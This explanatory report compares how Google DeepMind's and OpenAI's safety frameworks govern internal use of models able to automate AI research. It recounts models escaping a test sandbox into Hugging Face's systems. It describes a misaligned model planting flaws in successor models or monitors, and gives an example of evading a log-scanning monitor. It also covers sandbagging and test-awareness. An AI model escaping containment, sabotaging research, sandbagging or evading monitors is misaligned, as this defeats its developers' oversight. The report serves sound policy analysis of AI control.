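# What Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's Safety Frameworks Require Before Internal Use of Models That Can Automate AI Research

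## What the two frameworks are and why internal use matters

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, each publish rules for handling AI models that could contribute to disasters. Google's rules are called the Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI's are called the Preparedness Framework. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts an outcome as "severe harm" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the same phrase without giving numbers.

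Other developers have similar documents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Companies revise these documents often. Google's latest is version 3.1, from April 2026, and OpenAI's is version 2, from April 2025. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was working on a replacement. OpenAI also has a newer document with a similar name, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit legal duties in California and the European Union. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

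### The common logic

Both frameworks commit the company to putting protections in place before it goes further with a model that has certain dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind identifies these capabilities by starting from the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and working out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to take one of them. It calls each such set a Critical Capability Level. Google has defined these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and AI research itself, and in version 3.1 it added lower "Tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and "AI self-improvement", which is the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, including research that improves the system itself. Each area has a High threshold for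 models that would make existing dangers significantly worse and a Critical threshold for models that would create unprecedented dangers.

Next the company tests the model. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, so that it is warned before the model reaches that level. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and can follow them with slower work by human experts or outside laboratories. If the model has crossed a threshold, the company adds safeguards that protect the model from theft or limit what a user, or the model itself, can do with the dangerous ability. Then OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google's framework assigns this decision to "the appropriate governance function".

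The tests matter a great deal because Google's framework treats a model that has reached none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, with no further justification required. But tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities because users keep finding better ways to draw them out.

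### Safety cases

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Older industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Operators of British nuclear plants write safety cases, as do European air traffic authorities before they change how they run a section of airspace. Britain began to require them from offshore oil operators after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to explain why its particular installation, run in a particular way, is acceptably safe, and inspectors look for flaws in that explanation rather than only checking whether the operator followed a list.

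A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. For a passenger lift in an office building, the claim could be that the lift is safe for carrying up to eight people between specified floors. The argument might be that the car can fall only if every rope breaks and the emergency brake also fails, that each rope can hold the full load alone, and that the brake grips the rails whenever the car moves too fast, with or without electricity. The evidence would be load tests on the ropes, a record of a drop test on the brake, and the maintenance log. An assessor can challenge any part of the case, for instance by asking whether all the ropes came from one faulty batch, in which case they might break together. The safety case covers only the use stated in the claim, so it would no longer apply if the building's owner started moving pallets of paper in the same lift.

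That last feature matters for AI because a case for releasing a model to the public as a chatbot does not cover using the same model on the company's own code. Google DeepMind defines a safety case as "an assessable argument" that shows how the company has reduced the severe risks tied to a critical level to an acceptable point. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no document by that name, but its Safeguards Report serves a similar purpose. For the danger that a model itself causes harm, OpenAI lists claims that such a report could defend. The company might show that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, that its training reliably rules out harmful actions, that human and automated monitoring would catch harmful actions in time, or that it lacks the access it would need to cause harm. One of these may be enough if the evidence for it holds. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI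 named safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

### Internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), the fullest early study of internal deployment, defines it as making a system available for use "exclusively for the developing organization". The report comes from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. OpenAI now treats internal deployment as the second of three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests a model inside sandboxes, closed computing environments that restrict what a program can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

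In practice, research and internal deployment differ in how much the model can access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. Once a model is in internal use, employees can connect it to the internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an account of the same post by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The boundary is not always clear. When OpenAI models broke out of their closed environment in July 2026 and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, they were taking a cybersecurity test, which would belong to the research stage in OpenAI's scheme. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* treats the same event as a failure of internal deployment. Anyone checking whether a company followed its rules therefore has to determine first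 which stage a given use belonged to.

Internal use includes use by programs, such as an automated process that calls a model thousands of times overnight to write and run experiments, even if no employee is prompting it. Stix and colleagues count AI systems among those with "privileged access" to an internal model, whereas the glossary in Google's framework mentions only releases to Google employees.

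Companies can use models internally long before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023. It finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 but gave outsiders access only in early 2024. Some models may never be released, and Stix and colleagues give two reasons to expect companies to keep more models internal. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour an AI company has, so a system that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on sale. And a company that believes the first to build a human-level system will take the whole market has little reason to sell its best model to rivals. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they had few cases to draw on because companies publish so little about internal use, but later disclosures fit their prediction. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the share of OpenAI's computing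 power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months, and that Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing over 80% of such code at Anthropic.

An internal model may also have weaker protections than the public one. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which skip the training that makes a public model refuse harmful requests. Staff have reason to want fewer safeguards because safeguards can reduce a model's abilities, and faults that customers never see do less harm to a company's reputation. Yet the internal model may have far wider permissions, such as reading the company's unpublished methods, changing the code that will train its successor, and running code it has written on the company's machines. Stix and colleagues offered much of this as informed speculation. Some of it has since changed at OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company began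 to monitor every internal deployment that uses tools.

### Why a model that can do AI research is a special case

If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, most of the people who might misuse it are outside the company. Most of the danger therefore begins at release, and a rule that applies then covers it. Google DeepMind follows this reasoning for all its misuse levels. It requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, on the ground that background checks and access restrictions already deal with its own staff. Transformer, however, lists a malicious insider with an unrestricted model among the biggest worries about internal deployment.

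A model that is good at AI research is most valuable inside the laboratory that built it, where the code, computing power and unpublished results are. A company could run such a model for a year, have it write most of the software that trains the next one, release neither, and never trigger a rule that applies only at release. Google changed its framework for this reason. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that Google had been reviewing safety cases before external launches and would now also review them for large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities, because these "can also pose risk". Version 3.1 uses the term "high-risk internal deployment" for uses that could enable severe threats, and gives automating machine-learning research as an example. OpenAI's framework lists AI agents "deployed only internally"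 among the systems it can cover, and at the Critical threshold OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release.

Internal use also provides evidence of how close a model is to the research levels. Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own record of progress to make this judgment. Tests for weapons or hacking abilities have to be conservative, because an outsider might work harder to extract a dangerous ability than the company's testers did.

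### The harms the frameworks name

One concern, raised by OpenAI, is that a major acceleration in AI research could bring new abilities and risks so quickly that the company's current practices would fail to identify them. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and sets its alarm one step short of a dangerous level. In January, the newest model is two steps short of that level and passes. If models improve by one step a quarter, the April test sets off the alarm with a step to spare. But if AI has sped up research to four steps a quarter, the April model is already two steps past the dangerous level. Google allows for this by reserving the option to test more often or move its alert thresholds. Neither company claims that such an acceleration has happened. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported the company's own finding of "no significant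 end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though parts of the work were becoming automated with humans still involved.

A second danger is a misaligned model, meaning one whose behaviour serves aims its developers did not intend, working on the company's own systems. Stix and colleagues describe how this could go unnoticed. The company gives a model access to its code and computing power to do research, and the model produces code faster than engineers can review it. If it has covert aims, it can plant flaws in the next model or in the monitoring tools that staff rely on to detect problems. Transformer's examples are altered figures, buried results and hints that send researchers down dead ends, all hard to catch in a field where nobody knows the right answer in advance. The model does not need a hostile goal, since the same behaviour could come from pursuing an instruction too single-mindedly.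 Google's Tracked level for this danger applies when a model knows enough about its situation, and can evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". OpenAI covers much of the same danger under cybersecurity, where the concern is a model that can work unaided for long periods and get past sandboxes and monitors, which could leave OpenAI unable to keep track of any other risk.

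The third harm is theft of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's monitoring and train away its refusals. A thief could also use a research-capable model to help build a stronger one. Google DeepMind warns that a stolen model able to replace whole teams of researchers could quickly give a well-equipped actor far more powerful systems, which "could be catastrophic" if no effective defence exists. Google's security measures are also meant to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. Google considers theft less dangerous at the lower of its two research levels, where a model speeds up research without fully automating it. It expects that speed-up to come from many models built into a company's way of working, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. Google uses this as an argument against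 the most expensive security at that level.

Stix and colleagues warn that a company whose internal systems improve rapidly out of public view could gain enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions. Neither framework develops this danger. Google mentions "structural risks" alongside misuse and misalignment but does not define them, and OpenAI measures severe harm only in casualties and dollars.

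### Proposals and laws for internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025, concluded that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". Stix and colleagues wanted companies to extend their safety frameworks to internal use, with tests for covert scheming before staff get access, and to set rules on who may use an advanced system and for what. They proposed a standing board to oversee internal deployment decisions and a standing team to enforce the rules day to day. Companies would also share information about internal systems with selected staff and government agencies, and draw up emergency plans with governments. In support, Stix and colleagues noted that makers of new chemicals and pesticides, and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, already work under limits on internal access and use. They also read more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the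 United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use. Google's extension of safety case reviews five months later partly met the first proposal.

The US state laws that explicitly mention internal use require little. California's SB 53 was the only one in force in July 2026. It requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and to send the state regular reports that are not made public. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that these laws set no minimum standard of quality for companies' safety practices. In the United States, what a developer must do before using a model for its own research therefore depends mostly on its own written policies.

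## Finding the text in force: the versions from 2023 to 2026

Both companies have changed what they require before their staff use a research-capable model, so the rules that apply to an internal use depend on its date. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework and lists them, with dates, at the end of the latest one. OpenAI has published two, replacing *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with version 2 after sixteen months. The table compares what the six versions require the company to show before it internally uses a model that can speed up or automate AI research.

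| Version | Trigger | What the company must show | Uses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google 1.0, 17 May 2024 | Either of two research thresholds | Nothing specific; a safety case is one option on a menu | None named for these thresholds |
| Google 2.0, 4 February 2025 | A research threshold, classed as a misuse risk | An adequate safety case | General availability only |
| Google 3.0, 22 September 2025 | A research threshold, now in a domain of its own | An adequate safety case | External and "large scale" internal deployment |
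| Google 3.1, 17 April 2026 | A research threshold, or a lower tracked level for stealth | Acceptable residual risk, with a safety case at the research thresholds | External and "high-risk" internal deployment |
| OpenAI beta, 18 December 2023 | High or Critical risk in "model autonomy" | A risk score, after safeguards, of Medium or lower to deploy and High or lower to develop further | External release and further development |
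| OpenAI version 2, 15 April 2025 | High or Critical capability in self-improvement | At High, strong security; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards | Development, external release and some agents used only internally |

Neither company's latest framework has a rule for uses that began under an earlier version. If a Google team started running a model in October 2025 and was still running it in May 2026, version 3.1 does not specify whether the team needed a new review when the wording changed.

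### Google: from an optional safety case to a rule for internal use

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework did not require a safety case for anything. It described four levels of protection for deployed models, from ordinary safety training at level 0 to blocking all access to the dangerous ability at level 3. Safety cases first appeared at level 2, where Google would use one to set a target for how well the safeguards had to work, and would deploy the model only after testers had attacked the safeguards and found that they met the target. Level 2 also included some protection against improper access by staff, such as automated monitoring and logging of "large-scale internal deployments". But Google called the levels illustrative and left matching them to thresholds as future work. The framework therefore required no particular document for a model that reached one of the research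 thresholds, whether Google released the model or kept it internal.

Version 1.0 had a stopping rule. If a model reached a test threshold before the right protections were ready, Google "would put on hold further deployment or development", or add measures such as more precise tests. The rule may never have had much effect, since Google aimed to have the framework working by early 2025 and replaced it in February 2025.

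Version 2.0 of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) made safety cases compulsory, but only before "general availability deployment". Google had to write one for each critical level a model had reached, and a corporate governance body had to find it adequate. Google classed the research thresholds as misuse risks. It worried that someone would get hold of a model that speeds up AI progress and use it to build other powerful systems. On that view, the danger comes from release and theft, and there is little reason to require a safety case when Google's own researchers use the model.

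Version 2.0 also had a section on deceptive alignment, Google's term for AI systems that purposefully undermine human control, which is a danger even if a model is never released. Google proposed that developers write safety cases for this risk too, arguing either that the model was incapable of substantially undermining control or that automated monitoring would catch any attempt. Testers would check the monitoring argument by attacking the safeguards in control evaluations. Google described this as the approach it expected to take "looking forward", so it created no duty in 2025. Google also weakened the stopping rule, writing that a response plan "may involve" pausing deployment or development.

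Version 3.0 extended the duty to internal use. Google DeepMind moved machine-learning research from the misuse section to its own section. Besides theft and misuse, it now mentioned that research ability may come with a greater ability to undermine human control, and may tempt companies into larger and riskier deployments. Google could begin an external or "large scale" internal deployment of a model at a research threshold only after the appropriate governance function had found the safety case adequate. It did not define "large scale". It also exempted further development from this review, so it could keep training such a model without a safety case if it considered the security of the weights adequate. Version 3.0 dropped the sentence about putting work on hold, and version 3.1 did not restore it.

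Seven months later, in version 3.1, Google replaced "large scale" with "high-risk". A high-risk internal deployment may now begin only after "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". The rule now depends on the purpose of the use instead of its size, which makes it wider in some cases and narrower in others. Suppose five researchers let a model that has reached a research threshold write and run training experiments overnight. Under version 3.0, Google could have argued that this was not a large-scale deployment. Version 3.1 seems to cover it, because automating machine-learning research is one of Google's own examples of high risk. If 50,000 employees used the same model to summarise their email, the deployment would plainly be large in scale, but version 3.1 probably leaves it out because it is hard to see how that use could enable a severe threat.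 Google's list of changes for version 3.1 omits the switch to "high-risk", although it is the most important change to the internal-use rule.

In version 3.0, Google's whole assessment of its safeguards was a safety case. In version 3.1, the basic document is a residual risk assessment, and Google adds a safety case when the model has reached a critical level. Google also tightened its conditions for accepting the risk of a research-capable model by changing "if, for example", which had made them illustrations, to "if".

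Version 3.1 also merged misalignment with machine-learning research. In version 3.0, misalignment had been a separate section that Google described as "illustrative only", with two levels of "instrumental reasoning" and no conditions for accepting the risk. The new tracked level, called Stealth and Situational Awareness, repeats the definition of the lower level almost word for word. Google thus moved this threshold down from critical to tracked, but attached duties to it for the first time. Google must now periodically assess the residual risk, taking high-risk internal deployments into account, and add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, where it finds the risk unacceptable without them. This level does not require a safety case. Google dropped the higher of the two old levels, which covered models that might undermine human control even while Google monitored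 their outputs, and version 3.1 has no separate threshold for such models.

### OpenAI: from risk scores to reports

OpenAI's December 2023 beta placed AI research under "model autonomy" rather than in its own category. "Model autonomy" also covered a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and survive outside the company's control. In each category, OpenAI would score a model's risk from Low to Critical, before and after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was High or lower.

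A footnote determines how this applied to internal use. It defined deployment as the range of ways of releasing a technology "for external impact", and development as the range of activities that enhance the technology. Staff use is not an external release, so the Medium limit did not apply to it. OpenAI could use a model on its own code even if the model's research ability had earned it a High score on autonomy. The remaining requirement was to have protected the model against theft by the time it reached High, which OpenAI said might include limiting access to a short list of named people.

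The limit on development took effect only at Critical, the level for a model that could do AI research with no human help. OpenAI would then stop improving the model, except to make it safer, until safeguards had brought its score back down to High. It also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. But the rule restricted further development of the Critical model itself, so a company could argue that it did not cover using that model to build a different one.

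In version 2, OpenAI made self-improvement its own category. OpenAI reasoned that a rapid acceleration in AI abilities would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to remedy, and that the tests for research ability differ from those for surviving and replicating. It moved replication and the ability to work alone for long periods to a list of topics for further research. OpenAI also abandoned the scores. Under the beta, it had planned to measure safeguards by rerunning the same capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now called flawed. Version 2 relies instead on a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report.

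Version 2 no longer limits deployment to external release, since OpenAI can count a significant agent that only its staff use as a covered system. For a model at High in self-improvement, however, the duty attached to the threshold is much the same as before. A general rule calls for sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys any covered system at High, but the only safeguard it lists for this category is strong security. Among the thresholds, only cybersecurity triggers safeguards against a misaligned model in "large-scale internal deployment", as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also notes. Outside the thresholds, OpenAI lists a misalignment report as a "potential response" for models that can act alone over long periods and are High in any category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) promised stronger requirements for what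 counts as reducing a risk enough, but an internal user of a model at High in self-improvement would have noticed little difference.

The rule became stricter at the Critical level. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and version 2 has no exception for safety work. The passage on Critical models is headed "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", which suggests that staff use alone triggers the duty, but the text beneath mentions safeguards only "during development". To apply the duty to internal use, a reader has to argue that using a Critical model for research is part of developing it, or that the heading broadens the text.

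Both companies also gave up fixed schedules for testing. OpenAI's beta called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute, which combines the computing power spent on the model with improvements in training methods, more than doubled. Google's version 1.0 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. These schedules would have covered models used only internally. Google now ties its full assessment to a new model's first external deployment, with other checks "as appropriate" during development. OpenAI tests before each covered deployment, which can include an internal agent, and may pick a version to test during development if its forecasts point to severe risk. Google therefore has no fixed date by which it must find out whether a model meant only for internal use has crossed a threshold.

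### The announced rewrite

OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not publish an update in time. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to get that rating, and linked to the framework of April 2025. OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework.

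According to Constantin, OpenAI says the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems it builds. Two events prompted the decision. OpenAI found that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during testing. The 2023 date is more accurate for how OpenAI makes decisions than for its rules on internal use. The Safety Advisory Group and the leadership's final say date from the beta, but the self-improvement category, the two reports and the coverage of internal agents were all added in 2025.

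OpenAI announced some new rules before it had a new framework, and none of them are in version 2. It now requires a monitoring system that samples every token (the small units of text a model reads and writes) while the model is working, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on every model at least as capable as its Sol model. Since 7 August the requirement has also covered all use of Astra with tools, including use by staff. Monitoring had not been running on the model that broke out because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. An OpenAI team that ran Astra with tools but without monitoring in September 2026 would have broken the announced rule but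 might still have complied with the published framework.

### Whether a later text exists

Neither company appears to have published a newer version by December 2026, though the evidence for this is indirect. Google's own list of changes dates its higher security and new tracked tiers to version 3.1, in April. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported both changes on 23 September, and its headline could be mistaken for news of a fifth version. Google also has no obligation to issue another version soon. In version 3.0 it committed to updating the framework at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it committed only to reviewing it that often. The cover page shows the version number and date, so it is easy to check which Google text is in force.

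OpenAI was still using its old ratings in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November that the company had rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical under its safety framework, up from High for its previous cyber model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not replace version 2.

OpenAI's post of 18 November on managing frontier risk describes new safety cases and a safety review between research and staff use. That review is the closest thing to a new internal-use rule. Version 2 calls for a review before internal use only where the framework covers that use, as it can for significant agents, and it has no document called a safety case. The post describes the company's practice, and OpenAI did not present it as an amendment to the framework. For an internal use late in 2026, version 2 therefore still applies to thresholds and reports,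 and the post describes what else OpenAI says it does.

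## Judging whether a model has reached the threshold

Most duties in both frameworks apply only once a model reaches a capability threshold. Anyone judging an internal use therefore needs to know how the company defines its thresholds, how it tests for them, and whether it tested in time. Google has three thresholds relevant to research use, and OpenAI has two.

### Google's thresholds and their changing wording

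Google's lower research threshold is "ML R&D acceleration level 1", where ML R&D stands for machine-learning research and development. Under version 3.1 of its framework, a model reaches this level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate as a result. A model reaches the higher threshold, "ML R&D automation level 1", if it can do all the work of any team of Google researchers trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Earlier versions worded both definitions differently.

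| Version | Lower research threshold | Example of the speed-up | Higher research threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | "Could significantly accelerate" research at a leading laboratory if deployed widely | Algorithmic progress 3 times as fast | Could automate the whole research pipeline at a fraction of human labour costs |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "Can or has been used" to speed up AI development | AI progress 2 times as fast as in 2020–2024 | Can automate the whole pipeline at a competitive cost |
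| 3.0 and 3.1, September 2025 and April 2026 | "Has been used" to speed up AI development | None | Can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost |

In the first two versions, a model only had to be able to speed up research. Suppose a new model would double the pace of progress if Google's researchers adopted it, but none of them has used it yet. It would have reached the lower threshold in Google DeepMind's version 2.0. Version 3.0 dropped the word "can", so the same model stays below the threshold until researchers have used it and progress has sped up. This fits poorly with Google's description of a critical level as the smallest set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm, because a model could cross this threshold once researchers had used it and sped up their work, without any change to its weights.

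Google may have preferred the new wording because real progress is better evidence than a test score, since a laboratory can automate many separate tasks without moving faster overall. But version 2.0 already allowed both kinds of evidence, so Google could have used its own experience without dropping "can".

The threefold and twofold figures were only examples, and they may describe about the same speed. AI progress comes partly from better methods ("algorithmic progress") and partly from more computing power. If the two contribute equally, and methods improve three times as fast while computing power grows as before, overall progress is twice as fast, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. The current text has no figure, so one reviewer at Google could take "substantially" to mean 1.3 times the old pace and another 3 times.

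Google also replaced the fixed baseline of 2020–2024 with "historical rates". If research sped up by 30% a year and Google compared each year with the one before, it would never see more than a 30% rise. After three years, however, research would be about 2.2 times as fast as at the start, which is past the old example.

Google kept the word "can" in the higher threshold, so it could test for automation before anyone relied on the model. The cost condition is now easier to meet, since the model's cost has to be comparable to human labour costs rather than a fraction of them. Because cost is part of the definition, a model could reach the threshold only through a fall in computing prices. If a team costs $5 million a year and the model needs $20 million of computing power to do the same work, the model would fall short until the price of that computing power fell by three quarters.

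The phrase "any team" is harder to interpret. If it means at least one team, a model that can replace a single small group has reached the level. If it means every team, the requirement is close to the old standard of automating the whole pipeline. Google's warning about the theft of such a model makes more sense under the second reading.

Google's other relevant threshold is the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if Google cannot rule out that the model would evade oversight and undermine human control, regardless of its research skill. For example, a coding model might read the configuration files on its machine, work out that a script searches the logs for certain commands, and get the same result with commands that the script ignores. A model can reach this level without having done anything like this, whereas it reaches the acceleration level only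 after the speed-up has happened.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI defines a model as High in self-improvement when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. OpenAI gives no figure for how much this would speed up research. Extra engineers would help a lot if researchers mostly wait for code, but not much if they mostly wait for computing power.

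It is also unclear whether a model must already have had this impact. OpenAI describes its thresholds in general as things a system "might be able to" do or help someone do. On that reading, a model with enough potential would count as High before any staff had adopted it.

OpenAI equates Critical with fully automated AI research and gives two indicators of it. The "leading indicator" is a research agent with superhuman ability. The "lagging indicator" is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that this continues for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

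If "several months" means six, or about 26 weeks, OpenAI would produce six generations in that time. At the 2024 pace, six generations would have taken 120 weeks, or more than two years. A single generation finished in four weeks would not be enough, nor would a steady pace of one every eight weeks, even though that is 2.5 times as fast as in 2024.

The lagging indicator is hard to meet because it counts calendar time, including the weeks researchers spend waiting for the model to train. If training takes 8 of the 20 weeks and work by people takes the other 12, a model that did all of the people's work instantly would still need eight weeks to produce a new generation, unless it also found a way to shorten training. OpenAI would have automated its researchers' work without meeting the lagging indicator. It would then have to rely on the leading indicator, but OpenAI does not define "superhuman"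 or name a test for it.

Google's acceleration level has no number comparable to the one in OpenAI's lagging indicator. Google once gave a doubling of pace as an example, which would shorten a 20-week generation to 10 weeks, while OpenAI's indicator would require shortening it to four. The comparison is rough because Google's example applied to its lower threshold and OpenAI's figure applies to its higher one. OpenAI may also change its definitions when it rewrites the framework.

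### How each company decides

Google's main tool is the early warning evaluation, a test designed around a specific threat. During the test, Google tries to give the model extra software and computing power so that the result reflects what people are likely to build with it. For the research levels, Google DeepMind may also use data on its own research speed, but it does not specify which data. It could look at how long comparable projects take, or how much computing power each new method saves. These figures reflect real work, but they could also improve because Google hired more people, bought more chips or had one very good idea, so Google would have to separate out the model's contribution. It expects any speed-up to come from many models working together.

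In version 3.0, Google could base its alert threshold for research on data about its own progress instead of test scores. In version 3.1, the alert for any critical level may draw on tests, expert assessments and other information. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan, which usually centres on new safeguards. If Google decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. The tracked level for stealth has no alert threshold.

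Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomed the new tracked levels but concluded that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That criticism applies especially to the acceleration level, because nobody outside Google has the data on how fast its research moves.

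OpenAI starts with "scalable evaluations", automated tests that measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability. It decides in advance which score on each test would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI aims to run the tests at the model's strongest settings, on a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Whatever the scores, the Safety Advisory Group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" to gather more evidence. OpenAI describes the final decision as a "holistic judgment" that also considers how reliable the tests are.

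To judge whether a model has reached High in self-improvement, the group has to infer a great deal from test scores. An automated test can show that a model fixes a bug or reproduces a published result, but the threshold concerns the model's effect on every researcher in the company. OpenAI says it tracks a danger only if it can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for harm, and self-improvement is hard to test that closely. A more direct test would give similar projects to researchers with and without the model and compare their progress. OpenAI's framework would allow this as a deep dive but does not require it.

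A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. If a model does this, OpenAI plans to find a way around the problem or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Google has a related worry with Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on Google's safety report, says the model is much more likely than earlier Gemini models to recognise when it is taking a test, and that the evidence on whether this distorts the results is mixed. If a model holds back only during tests, its effect on real research will still be visible, which is an argument for Google's use of its own data.

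### Whether the tests come early enough

Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment before a new model's first external deployment if it is a small release to trusted testers and the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. After a round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, Google runs lighter checks for capability gains since the last fully assessed version. These checks therefore suit updates to a released model better than a new model that has never been fully assessed.

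If Google finished a new model in January, gave it to its researchers in February and released it in August, the only fixed deadline for a full assessment would be the August release. Google's rule on high-risk internal deployments can reasonably be read as implying an earlier check, because it applies to models that have reached certain thresholds, and Google could not follow it without first finding out whether a model had reached one. But Google has not committed to that reading.

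Even a full assessment in January would miss the acceleration level, because nobody would have used the model yet. Researchers would start using it in February, and by May they might be finishing experiments faster. By the time Google could show that AI progress itself had sped up, the model might have helped design its successor. Google would then need a safety case for any further high-risk use, but it would not have had one for the use that produced the evidence.

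Alert thresholds could narrow this gap. If last year's model made research 40% faster and Google treated that as an alert, it could prepare safeguards and begin a safety case before the next model reached its researchers. But the alerts are set only slightly below the critical level, so one large improvement could take a model past both at once. An alert based on research speed would also come late, like the critical level itself, because the speed-up has to happen before anyone can measure it. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google has to assess it and make a plan, but it does not have to delay internal use while it does so.

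An alert based on test scores would work better because Google can test a model before anyone uses it. Google's framework allows such an alert for AI research but does not require one. Alert thresholds therefore fill the gap only if Google chooses to base them on test scores and runs the tests before internal use.

The stealth level also covers part of the gap. Google can test whether a model has reached this level before researchers adopt it. If it has, it needs a risk review before high-risk internal use, even if it has not sped up research. The review deals with the danger that the model undermines human control, but would not have to address the danger that research outpaces Google's safety practices.

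OpenAI's deadline comes earlier. Its framework requires tests for significant internal agents before internal use begins, and the safety review it described in November also takes place before then. If High depends on a model's potential, OpenAI can decide whether the model has reached that threshold before its staff adopt it.

The lagging indicator for Critical, however, is met even later than Google's acceleration level because the speed-up has to last for several months. In the six-month example, OpenAI would have finished six generations of models by then, so it has to rely on the leading indicator to catch the change earlier. The Safety Advisory Group may request a deep dive when automated tests suggest that a model is nearing Critical, and OpenAI promises to start working on safeguards once a system seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

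### What the companies have found

Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Argon found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", which implies that Google does not think it has reached the acceleration level. The words "end-to-end" matter because AI can speed up one task far more than the whole project. If writing code takes 30 of a project's 100 days and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 73 days, which is about 1.4 times as fast. Because the definition gives no figure, Google can call that insignificant, and an outsider who disagrees has no standard to cite.

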